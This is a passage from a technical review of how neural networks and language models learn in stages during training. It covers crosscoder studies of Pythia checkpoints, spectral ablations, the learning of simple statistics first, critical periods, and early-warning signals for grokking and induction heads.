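For a given token, the strength fᵢ of feature i is the same at every checkpoint. The vector dᵢ(t) gives the feature's direction at checkpoint t, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there. The fitting procedure penalises long vectors, so it shrinks dᵢ(t) at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders with up to 98,304 features to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features already existed in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered at around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000, and some appeared much later.

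Until then, the models had mostly learned how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow which. This was enough to explain the rapid early fall in the loss. At around step 1,000, most features also turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and after that they rotated slowly.

This looks like a boundary between two stages, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how abrupt it was. The nearest ones to step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the change could have taken a few dozen steps or more than a thousand. Ge and colleagues found that some individual features formed abruptly and others gradually, so the features don't resolve the question either.

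Ge and colleagues also counted how many directions the features occupied, giving less weight to features that overlap, so two features with the same direction count as half a direction each. The total fell and then rose at around step 1,000, eventually reaching about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in the smaller model. This resembles the first two of Li and colleagues' three phases, although the measure and the layer are different. Ge and colleagues don't report a later fall matching the third.

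The evidence that simple features come before complex ones is mixed. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, the more complex ones tended to peak later. But the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order is clearer within a single task. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the performance of the model being studied, so these features contributed to its answers.

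### What changes after accuracy levels off

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to study subject-verb agreement in models with about 1 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent after 4 billion, then stayed stable up to 286 billion.

To find out which features made the model prefer the correct verb, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would weaken that preference. They did this at each checkpoint and divided each effect by the feature's total over all the checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 at three checkpoints would score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The table shows some of the features in Pythia-1B.

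| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Importance shifted from features for particular words and word pieces to more general grammatical features. Part of this shift happened between 4 and 286 billion tokens, when accuracy hardly changed. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over a longer period. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, many early features responded to only one language, and later ones responded to several. By the end of training, languages in the Latin script shared many more important features. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others.

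The model was therefore still changing how it did the task after its accuracy had levelled off. But the study can't show whether this happened in stages. Its three checkpoints show only the order of the changes, so a preposition feature that was absent at 4 billion tokens could have grown at any time in the remaining 99 per cent of the run. The scores are also shares, so they show when a feature mattered most but not how much. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the features is partly subjective and that their gradient-based estimates do not strictly guarantee a causal effect.

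### Looking back from the final model

A crosscoder analyses training in hindsight, because it calculates a feature's strength from all the checkpoints at once. Bayazit and colleagues always included the final checkpoint, and Ge and colleagues spread their checkpoints over the whole run, so later activations help to determine when a feature is active. A crosscoder might therefore find traces of a feature at an early checkpoint even if nobody could have recognised the feature at that point in training.

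Ge and colleagues checked for this by training linear probes, simple classifiers that use only one checkpoint's activations, to predict when each feature was active. The probes made fewer errors where the feature's vector was longer (average correlation −0.87). The length is therefore a reasonable guide to how clearly a checkpoint represents a feature, but the features the probes were trained to predict still came from the crosscoder.

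The choice of checkpoints can also create or remove whole groups of features. *Learning to Read Out* fitted a crosscoder to the unembedding matrix of Pythia-1B, treating each token's row of weights as a vector. With checkpoints from the start of training, 24 per cent of the features peaked early and then faded. That share dropped to 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256.

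### When the output weights lag behind

A model's predictions can't reflect what its last layer encodes until training has adjusted its output weights, the unembedding matrix, to use that information. *Learning to Read Out* compared the last layer's encoding with the model's predictions on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is". By training step 512, a linear probe could tell with almost perfect accuracy from the last layer of Pythia-6.9B whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A probe given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, so the information came from the model's processing.

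In all three Pythia models in the study, the unembedding matrix changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. To test whether the peaks in their six measures of change lined up by chance, the researchers shifted each measure in time independently and checked how often the peaks aligned as well as in the real data. The alignment was statistically significant for all three models. OLMo-2-7B had a peak at a similar fraction of training, but its result was not significant (p = 0.12).

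The researchers also trained four small, 31-million-parameter models to see what sets the timing. In three of them, they changed only the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which the matrix's typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The gap between what the probe could read and what the model could express also closed sooner. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06. Each setting had only one run, and the matrix held a much larger share of the weights than it would in a large model. Still, the experiment shows that a training setting can change when an apparent breakthrough occurs without much effect on the finished model.

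A sudden improvement in a model's answers early in training may therefore mark when its output weights catch up. The induction bump occurs around the same time, but induction is a partial exception because researchers can also measure where the heads attend, which doesn't depend on the output weights.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) looked for an even earlier sign. They took 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and names, and used probes to find the directions that represent each one in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They then measured how much of the loss gradient lay along those directions, compared with random directions and a random-label control. For 11 of the concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, this signal first peaked before the point in training when the concept was becoming easier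 to read most quickly. Some concepts had several peaks, so a model may resume learning a concept it has already partly learned.

The same order appears even in a two-layer linear network with a single mode. The gradient that reaches the hidden layer is proportional to √u(s − u), which is largest when the network has learned a third of the mode. The mode grows fastest later, when the network has learned half of it. An early peak in the gradient can therefore be part of one smooth S-shaped change rather than a separate stage.

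### Different dates for one circuit

Several of these studies measured when induction appeared, so comparing them shows how much the dates depend on the method. The table gives each date as a share of the training run.

| What researchers measured | Model | When it appears | Needs later checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of earlier text (Olsson and colleagues) | Large language models | 1 to 2 per cent of training | No |
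| Influence between repeated patterns (Lee and colleagues) | Pythia | Grows from 0.1 to 21 per cent | No |
| Previous-token features (Ge and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | 0.7 to 3.5 per cent | Yes |
| Induction features (Ge and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | Mostly 7 to 70 per cent | Yes |

The order of the last two rows fits the way the circuit works. But the induction features appear long after the bump that Olsson and colleagues described. One possible reason is that the first induction heads handle any repeated pattern, while the features in the crosscoder respond to particular kinds. Another is that Ge and colleagues looked at only one layer of the model and counted only features that met a strict rule. Whatever the reason, a circuit can start working in a short window and keep developing for much of the training run.

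### Two controlled tasks

A language model trained on ordinary text learns many skills at once, and the steps in which it learns each one can add up to a smooth learning curve. Two studies avoided this problem by training transformers on artificial tasks whose structure the researchers knew in advance.

In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) used a game in which potions change one stone into another. The eight stones correspond to the corners of a cube, and each potion changes a stone into one at the other end of an edge. The rules differ from round to round, so the model has to infer them from examples. In the main experiment, the examples left out one pair of opposite potions. The remaining potions connected the stones into two separate groups of four, and the model had to predict the missing potions' effects.

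A model with about 2 million parameters improved in jumps with plateaus in between. To explain them, Saha and colleagues split its accuracy into three factors: choosing one of the eight stones in the round, choosing the correct half of the cube, and choosing the correct stone within that half. The model learned them in three stages:

1. From about epoch 20 to 100, it learned to choose from the eight stones in the round instead of all 108 possible ones.
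2. From about epoch 100 to 240, it learned which stone was correct if the half was correct.
3. From about epoch 220 to 320, it learned to choose the correct half.

If each factor stayed at chance until the model learned it, accuracy would rise from 12.5 per cent after the first stage to 50 per cent after the second and 100 per cent after the third.

The model learned to choose the exact stone within the correct half before it learned to choose the half, because every stone has a reward value and these values show which stones are neighbours. A stone has three neighbours, and only one of them is in the other half. A model that has learned to choose a neighbour, and picks evenly among the three, therefore chooses from the correct half only a third of the time, but whenever it does, it chooses the right stone. The model's accuracy at choosing the half did dip for a while during the second stage.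 When Saha and colleagues hid all the reward values at test time, overall accuracy fell below 10 per cent.

The order thus followed a shortcut in the data, not just how broad each distinction was. Saha and colleagues also froze individual layers at different times during training. Freezing any given layer during certain periods delayed the later stages, which suggests that these stages depended on changes in particular layers at particular times. This result is better evidence of a causal sequence than the accuracy curve alone.

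The second study, *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026), generated sentences in an artificial language from a random grammar with three levels. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, and the symbols on the lowest level are the language's eight tokens. The transformer received only the tokens and had to predict the last one in each sentence.

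For this grammar, we can calculate the best possible loss for a model that uses only part of the structure. A model that assigns equal probability to all eight tokens has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. Suppose every symbol expands into three, and the model has learned which groups of three tokens the grammar allows. A quarter of all possible groups are allowed, so the two tokens before the last one leave an average of about 2.7 candidates for it, and the loss drops to about 0.9. To do better than that, the model has to infer the hidden symbols above the tokens, which let it use more of the sentence.

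The loss did fall in steps, with plateaus near the values Parley calculated. The model first learned local patterns, which correlate most strongly with the last token. In the early stages, it used only its first few layers. Later, the middle layers represented the most abstract symbols, and the layers after them refined the prediction.

This is the strongest evidence here for discrete stages in a transformer, because the plateaus follow from the grammar and can be found without the finished model. But the model was trained to predict only the last token of each sentence, while an ordinary language model predicts every token. The grammar also has a few levels with clearly different correlation strengths, and it isn't known whether correlation strengths in natural language are as clearly separated.

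## What stopping early leaves out

Gradient descent on a least-squares problem learns the strong directions first, so stopping it early leaves the weak ones mostly unlearned. It is less obvious what a real network learns last, or how much its performance depends on it.

### Simple statistics first

Researchers first described a network early in training by the function it computes. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that training starts with an essentially linear classifier, which then becomes more complex. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt looked instead at which statistics of the data a network uses. The first-order statistics of a set of images are the average pixel values, and the second-order statistics include the covariances between pixels. Higher-order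 statistics involve products of three or more pixel values. Suppose three pixels are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, but their product is always 1. Each pixel averages zero and no two are correlated, so the pattern appears only in the third-order statistics.

A network can use higher-order statistics without computing a more complex function. Refinetti and colleagues showed this with a single neuron that learned to separate two classes. The boundary between the classes stayed linear throughout training, but the neuron's weights first followed the difference between the class averages, then took the covariances into account, and finally the fourth-order statistics. For example, if the class averages differ equally on two inputs, but the first input has four times the variance of the second within each class, the weights start in the ratio 1 to 1 and move towards 1 to 4.

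For deeper networks, Refinetti and colleagues made imitations of CIFAR-10, called clones. In the simplest clone, each class was random images drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images. Two others came from image generators that also reproduced higher-order structure, one more accurately than the other. The researchers trained a ResNet on each clone and on the real images, from the same starting weights, and tested every network on real images. Training on the Gaussian clone gave the same accuracy as training on real images for about 50 steps, the middle clone for about 1,000 and the best one for about 2,000. The clones stopped matching the real images in the same order when the ResNet had already been trained on ImageNet, so the order doesn't depend on random starting weights.

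Two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, however. The experiments in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* therefore reversed the design. The researchers trained networks on real images and tested the checkpoints on altered or synthetic ones:

- They edited real images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class, while changing the images as little as possible. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned over 40 per cent of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the new class. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and a network that ignored the edit would score less than that.
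- They generated images that matched a class's low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier, and at a lower level, when the images matched only the distribution of each pixel than when they also matched the covariances. It later fell, often below chance.

The fall does not necessarily mean that the networks stopped using means and covariances. The synthetic images lack the higher-order structure of real ones, and its absence could mislead a network that has learned to rely on it. But an early checkpoint can do better on these images than the finished network, so the checkpoint is not just a less accurate version of that network.

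The researchers found a similar pattern in the Pythia models. They generated random text that matched the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs in the training data. The models' loss on this text was lowest between about steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The researchers attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model infers the statistics of a text from its earlier tokens.

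### Is it simplicity or frequency?

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) extended these results to a small transformer trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles. They tracked its loss on clones of the articles, each of which kept only interactions among up to a set number of tokens. The losses on the different clones stayed close for about 20 epochs. The loss on the simpler clones levelled off after about 60 epochs, while the loss on the clone with high-order interactions kept falling. In a simplified transformer trained on artificial sequences, the loss had distinct plateaus at the best values possible with two-token and three-token interactions.

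Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found the same order in a model that learns to remove noise from images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real CIFAR-10 images and on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. To explain this, they analysed a simple model with one weight vector in d dimensions. Let α be the overlap between this vector and a direction hidden in the data. From a random start, α is about 1/√d, and each step adds an amount proportional to

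α^(k − 1)

where k is the order of the simplest statistic that reveals the direction and affects the gradient. With d = 100, α starts at about 0.1. The growth is then proportional to 0.1 if the covariance reveals the direction (k = 2), but to 0.001 if only a fourth-order statistic does (k = 4). The number of examples needed grows roughly as d in the first case and at least as d³ in the second, or 100 compared with a million if we ignore constants. If the two kinds of structure share correlated hidden causes, however, the fourth-order direction also needs only about d examples. A network can therefore find complex structure early if simpler structure points towards it.

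Biderman and colleagues suggest another explanation. Networks may learn frequent patterns first, and low-order statistics may happen to describe those patterns well. The two explanations differ for a rare first name that is always followed by the same surname. This two-token pattern is simple, but a model seldom sees it, so an early checkpoint should lack it if frequency matters most. Work by Zucchet and colleagues, reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives some support to the frequency explanation. They found that models learn facts through a long plateau, shaped by how often different entities appear in the data. Li and colleagues' small linear model also learned frequent tokens first.

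A network that has learned only the simplest statistics has barely begun training. Refinetti and colleagues' standard runs lasted about 78,000 steps, so the Gaussian clone was as good as real data for less than 0.1 per cent of the run. In Pythia, step 256 comes less than 0.2 per cent of the way through. If developers stop a run halfway, the network is more likely to lack rare facts and weaker regularities than to lack everything beyond averages and covariances.

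### Removing the dominant directions

Dominant directions don't seem to carry most of a model's abilities, so an early stop that left only these could make the model much less capable. Li and colleagues deleted activation directions from fully trained models and found that Pythia-1B did as well on SciQ without its ten strongest directions as with them. With only those ten, it did no better than guessing among the four options, and with only the strongest fifty it scored 0.318. The other five models gave similar results, and removing the fifty strongest directions never changed a score by more than 0.011.

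Li and colleagues conclude that good performance requires the full spectrum, but their figures show that the models didn't need its strongest part. The comparison is also uneven, because removing the ten strongest of Pythia-1B's 2,048 directions still left 2,038. Ten weak directions on their own might do no better than the ten strong ones. The experiment shows that the strongest directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for answering SciQ questions, but not that a strong direction is less useful than a weak one.

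In the weights, the dominant part seems to matter much more. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) divides the singular values of attention weights into outliers and those within the range expected from noise. It sets some of them to zero and tests the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Guessing scores about 0.25 on both.

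| Singular values set to zero | Model | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outliers | Mistral-7B | 0.627 to 0.269 | 0.814 to 0.256 |
| Random non-outliers, 75 per cent as many as the outliers | LLaMA-1-7B | 0.352 to 0.292 | 0.761 to 0.754 |
| Random non-outliers, 75 per cent as many as the outliers | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.458 to 0.358 | 0.760 to 0.737 |
| Random non-outliers, as many as the outliers | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.458 to 0.329 | 0.760 to 0.710 |

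Mistral-7B performed no better than chance once its outlier singular values were removed. But about a third of the singular values in these matrices are outliers, so "dominant" here covers a far larger share than ten directions out of 2,048. In LLaMA-2-7B, the outliers also hold between 79 and 88 per cent of the total squared singular values, depending on the matrix. Removing an equal number of non-outliers therefore changes the weights much less. Dewage and colleagues also never tested both removals on the same model.

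The non-outliers were still useful. Removing a random selection of them lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 13 points, and these losses are larger than they look because guessing alone gives 25 points. In the last row of the table, LLaMA-2-7B lost about 60 per cent of its lead over guessing on MMLU but only 10 per cent on HellaSwag. Dewage and colleagues suggest that tasks that require knowledge depend on more of the spectrum.

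The value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, were an exception in LLaMA-3-8B. Groups of attention heads share these matrices, which have few outliers. Removing only 7,013 non-outliers from them lowered the MMLU score from 0.660 to 0.254. Dewage and colleagues therefore treat the boundary between outliers and noise as approximate.

### Variance, weight strength and importance

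The two studies can both be right, because one ranks directions by activation variance and the other by weight strength. Neither quantity measures how much a direction matters for a task. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by adding the contributions of three uncorrelated directions. Each contribution is the activation along the direction times a weight, so its variance is the activation's variance times the weight squared.

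| Direction | Variance of activation | Weight | Variance of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | 0.25 |

Direction A varies most and C has the largest weight, but B affects the model's choice most. Even B might not help the model choose correctly, since it could push the model toward the wrong answer as often as the right one.

If the model learned these weights by least squares, starting from zero, it would learn A first and C last. If we stopped training early, it could have learned only A, which has almost no effect on the answer. Stopping at the same point would do little damage if A contributed the most. So we can use a direction's variance to predict roughly when least squares will learn it, but whether we can leave it out depends on the task.

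Deleting directions from a finished model also differs from stopping training early. The layers of a finished model have adapted to one another, and its weak directions may not exist in the same form at an earlier checkpoint. To measure what a model loses when training stops early, researchers have to test the early checkpoints directly.

### Longer pretraining and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues did this by fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B from different points in its pretraining. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 conversations, and the other on about 17,700 from AlpacaFarm. Another language model then compared the two copies' answers on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. The Anthropic-HH copy's win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent as pretraining went on.

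The falling win rate suggests that fine-tuning data had more influence on models with longer pretraining. It doesn't show that longer pretraining made the Anthropic-HH copies worse. AlpacaFarm is closer to the benchmark, so the fall could mean that the AlpacaFarm copies improved. When Li and colleagues compared the Anthropic-HH copies with one another, those from later checkpoints won nearly half the time against the copy from the final checkpoint.

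The losses support this reading, because the later checkpoints adapted better to the fine-tuning data without a matching gain on other data. For the copies fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, loss on new conversations from that dataset kept falling with longer pretraining, but loss on AlpacaFarm levelled off or rose slightly.

In 2025, Springer and colleagues described a more serious version of this problem, which they called catastrophic overtraining. Li and colleagues report that Springer's group found too much pretraining can make a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that it performs worse after fine-tuning. A two-layer linear network shows one way sensitivity can grow. If its weights a and b are both 0.5, raising a by 0.1 raises the product ab by 0.05. Once the network has learned a mode of strength 4, both weights are 2 and the same change raises the product by 0.2. In least squares,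 by contrast, the output's sensitivity to the weights depends only on the inputs, so it stays fixed.

### Fewer kinds of answer after reinforcement learning

Developers also have to decide when to stop post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through three stages of post-training. The rank rose while the model trained on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward if an automatic check confirms its answer.

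After 2,400 steps of this reinforcement learning, the model did better than the starting model on a set of competition maths problems when each model had 16 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the starting model and a checkpoint from partway through training both did better than the 2,400-step model. Li and colleagues note an earlier report by Yue and colleagues that such training narrows the range of solutions a model explores.

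The ranking can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose model A has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, while model B solves the first problem half the time and never solves the second. With 16 attempts, A solves 28 per cent of the problems on average and B solves almost 50 per cent. With 256 attempts, A solves 99 per cent and B still solves about 50 per cent.

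Stopping this training early can therefore preserve solutions that further training would make very rare. Whether that is worth the lower success rate per attempt depends on how many attempts the user can make and whether there is a way to check the answers. The fall in effective rank fits this account, but Li and colleagues did not show that the lost directions had produced the lost solutions.

### What early training fixes

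Some effects of early training persist however long training continues. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same initial weights and the same training randomness. At a chosen step, they changed one network's weights by about 10⁻⁷. When they did this early, the two networks later disagreed on many test images. The loss was also much higher at some points on the straight line between their weights than at either end, so the networks had probably ended up in separate low-loss regions.

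The same change had far less effect after about training step 2,500 in a VGG-16 network and after a point between steps 100 and 500 in a ResNet-20. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this point marks the end of a chaotic phase.

The early phase seems to determine which solution a network reaches, but not necessarily how good that solution is. Two networks that each classify 90 per cent of the images correctly can disagree on up to 20 per cent of them. Critical periods are stronger evidence of lasting harm. Zhou and colleagues report Achille and colleagues' finding that poor-quality data can cause permanent damage early in training, but that networks can recover from the same data later. Refinetti and colleagues add that the damage came especially from defects in low-level statistics, which networks learn first.

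The network also keeps learning useful things after the chaotic phase. Zhou and colleagues studied this using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one image affects the outputs for others. In the lazy regime, this matrix stays fixed. In their networks it kept changing, but within a narrow range. When they switched to a fixed kernel partway through training, test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, especially after step 2,000. Stopping early therefore misses changes to the features themselves, as well as their fine-tuning. These experiments covered only image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, so the timing in language models could be quite different.

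### Which linear picture fits

Least squares is a better guide than power iteration to what happens when pretraining stops early. The checkpoint has learned frequent or simple structure but lacks much of the rest, which more training would add. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards looks more like power iteration, because stopping early leaves a mixture that further training would narrow.

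Neither method accounts for critical periods or the chaotic phase. In least squares with suitably small steps, a tiny change to the weights never grows, and training on good data gradually corrects the effect of bad data along every direction in which the good data vary. Power iteration also recovers from a small change unless the top eigenvalues are tied. Deflation is more like a critical period, since an inaccurate first direction makes the later ones inaccurate too. But deflation never revises a direction it has subtracted, while a neural network keeps training all its weights and still fails to recover.

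## Whether monitoring representations gives early warning

Some damage from early training is permanent, so developers would benefit from knowing about a change in a network before it happens. Researchers can describe a transition after training has ended, detect it as it happens, or forecast it. Suppose a model learns a skill between steps 6,000 and 6,200. Researchers describing the transition afterwards can use every checkpoint. Researchers trying to detect it at step 6,100 can use only the checkpoints up to that step. Researchers forecasting it have to predict when it will happen before it begins, perhaps at step 5,000, and can be wrong.

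Most research on stages only describes them after they have happened. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures for modular addition depend on knowing how the finished network solves the task, and a crosscoder needs checkpoints from later in training. Such measures may change before the model's behaviour does, but nobody could have computed them at that point in training.

A warning is also useless if it appears just as often in runs where nothing happens. To judge a warning, we need to know how far ahead it came, how often such warnings are false, and whether a simpler measure, such as the loss on held-out text, would have worked as well.

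### Warnings before grokking

Grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training data, is the usual test case. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) looked for a warning in the curvature of the loss. Xu's measure compares the weights that result from taking the same two training steps in opposite orders. Suppose a network has one weight, currently at 0, and two batches of data, A and B. The loss has a slope of 1 on both batches, but a curvature of 1 on A and 3 on B. With a step size of 0.1, a step on A moves the weight to −0.1, where the slope on B is 0.7, so a step on B then moves it to −0.17. In the opposite order, the weight ends at −0.19. The measure is the difference, 0.02, divided by the product of the lengths of the two first steps, 0.01, which is 2.

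Xu tracked this number in two small transformers. One had about 1.5 million parameters and learned SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The other had about 150,000 and learned to report how deeply brackets are nested. An alarm went off when the number passed both 20 and ten times its starting level. On SCAN, 12 runs grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of them, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and never went off in the twelfth. On the bracket task, it went off before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked.

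The alarm came early but did not reliably indicate when grokking would follow. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, it went off at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu reports that the lead, the number of steps from the alarm to grokking, closely fits a power law in the grokking time t. But if alarms come early, the lead will nearly equal t whatever the alarm measures. The fitted formula for SCAN, 0.149 × t^1.18, also fails for slow runs, because when t is more than about 39,000 steps it gives a lead longer than t, which is impossible.

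False alarms are another problem. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that the controls did not grok, and the alarm may still have gone off. The paper also cites controls on modular arithmetic in which curvature grew 30- to 50-fold, passing the tenfold part of the threshold, although the networks did not grok. One possible reason is that the formula divides by the slopes on both batches. If the slopes in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, the result would be 20 instead of 2, with no change in curvature. Slopes shrink once a network has fitted its training data, whether or not it will later grok.

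Xu also measured how concentrated the weights' path through training was along one direction. In one run on the bracket task, this concentration began to fall 2,300 steps before grokking. On SCAN, it kept rising during and after grokking. A monitor based on this measure would therefore need a different rule for each task.

A second measure uses the representation itself. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) divides the average squared distance between the centres of different classes by the average squared distance of examples from their own class centre. The ratio rises as the classes separate into tight clusters. Golwala computes it on held-out examples, so memorising the training set can't inflate it. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

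Golwala trained one-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 97 from eight random seeds. The models grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier (950 on average). An alarm based on the size of the weights came 450 steps late on average. One based on slowly changing gradients ranged from 2,300 steps early to 6,500 steps late.

The lead shrank when the network had more training data. In single runs, the alarm came 3,400 steps early with 20 per cent of the possible examples, 500 steps late with 40 per cent, and with no lead at 50 per cent. The longest lead was 14,800 steps, in a network that learned to combine reorderings of five objects and grokked at step 20,200, but the size of that network's weights gave 12,600 steps of warning.

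Golwala's paper gives no false-alarm rate and does not compare the alarm with an obvious baseline, held-out accuracy. Golwala counts a network as having grokked when this accuracy passes 95 per cent. In five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was therefore already rising, and an alarm set at 5 per cent accuracy might have given a similar warning. The alarm also did not guarantee grokking. When Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold for 500 steps after the alarm, two of three networks had not grokked by step 20,000.

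Changes in training can also make an alarm unreliable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a study of 466 grokking runs, combined several signals into a forecast with a median lead of 10,400 steps. The lead vanished when other training methods changed the usual link between grokking and the size of the weights. A spectral measure that needed no labels first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a new test because it responded mainly to the change in training method, not to the approach of grokking.

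### Forecasting induction in individual runs

Howe's most successful forecasts concern induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. Induction heads rely on a previous-token head, so Howe used the formation of that head as the warning.

The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language. Howe counted induction as present once repetition lowered a model's loss by at least 2 at two checks in a row, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head had formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs formed it in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). A training-loss threshold chosen with hindsight ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

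To turn this warning into a forecast, Howe used the errors in 15 of the runs to set an interval meant to contain the true date 90 per cent of the time. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the date in all 15 of the other runs. Howe published the rule before training new models. Its forecasts were correct for all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. These are good results, although ten runs are too few to distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from a 75 per cent one.

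The fixed 975-step rule did not hold in every setting, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and induction. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, in which induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning. This rule passed a third blind test on five new runs at another learning rate.

The proportional rule is much less precise, however. A warning at step 5,500 gives an interval from about 6,100 to 7,500, almost five times as wide as the original one. All 30 runs in the main experiment acquired induction within 1,750 steps of one another, so for those runs the new interval is not much narrower than the usual range. The rule is more useful when the settings have changed and the usual range is unknown.

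Howe tested for false alarms more carefully than the other two grokking studies did, using runs in which induction could not form. Some runs had no repetition in their training data, and others used models with only one layer. In the first language, the previous-token head never formed in these runs, so there were no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token helps even without repetition. In that language, the warning went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible.

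A stricter rule, which also required a slight improvement on repeated text at the same check, raised no false alarms in either language and gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning in the harder language. Howe counts 33 blocked runs in which a suitable rule raised no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

Public models show the same order, but researchers can't use them to test forecasts for individual runs. In Pythia, the previous-token head was visible after 1.07 billion tokens, when the models had almost no induction. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, induction was strong in all five versions that Howe examined. The previous-token head also came first in both generations of OLMo.

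The shared date in Pythia fits work by Aoyama and Wilcox, who in 2025 used the training settings to predict when induction heads form. As Howe describes it, their equation uses the batch size, the length of text the model processes at once and the statistics of token pairs. It gives the same date for every random seed, but that date can be calculated before training starts. In Howe's main experiment, the best single date would have been step 6,525, with an error of at most 875 steps. Monitoring the previous-token head reduced the error to about 150 steps, but it required waiting until most of the time had passed.

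None of these tests is an independent replication. Howe both designed the rule and ran the blind tests, and Xu's new tasks extend Xu's own earlier work. Publishing a rule in advance guards against adjusting it to fit the results, but another group could still find that the rule depends on details of the code or the artificial languages. Howe's forecasts also cover only one skill, for which researchers already knew what to look for.

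*Understanding AI from the Inside* states that the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a network's solution is, has not yet predicted a transition before it happened. This claim and Howe's can both be true, because Howe measured attention patterns instead of this coefficient. The review also states more broadly that nearly all evidence linking internal changes to later behaviour is retrospective. Howe's blind tests are an exception, but a single set of tests on small transformers does not refute that statement.

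The review also describes forecasts made without monitoring a training run. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made a skill appear in weaker models than usual. By measuring how this effect depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the skill.

### Spectral alarms in post-training

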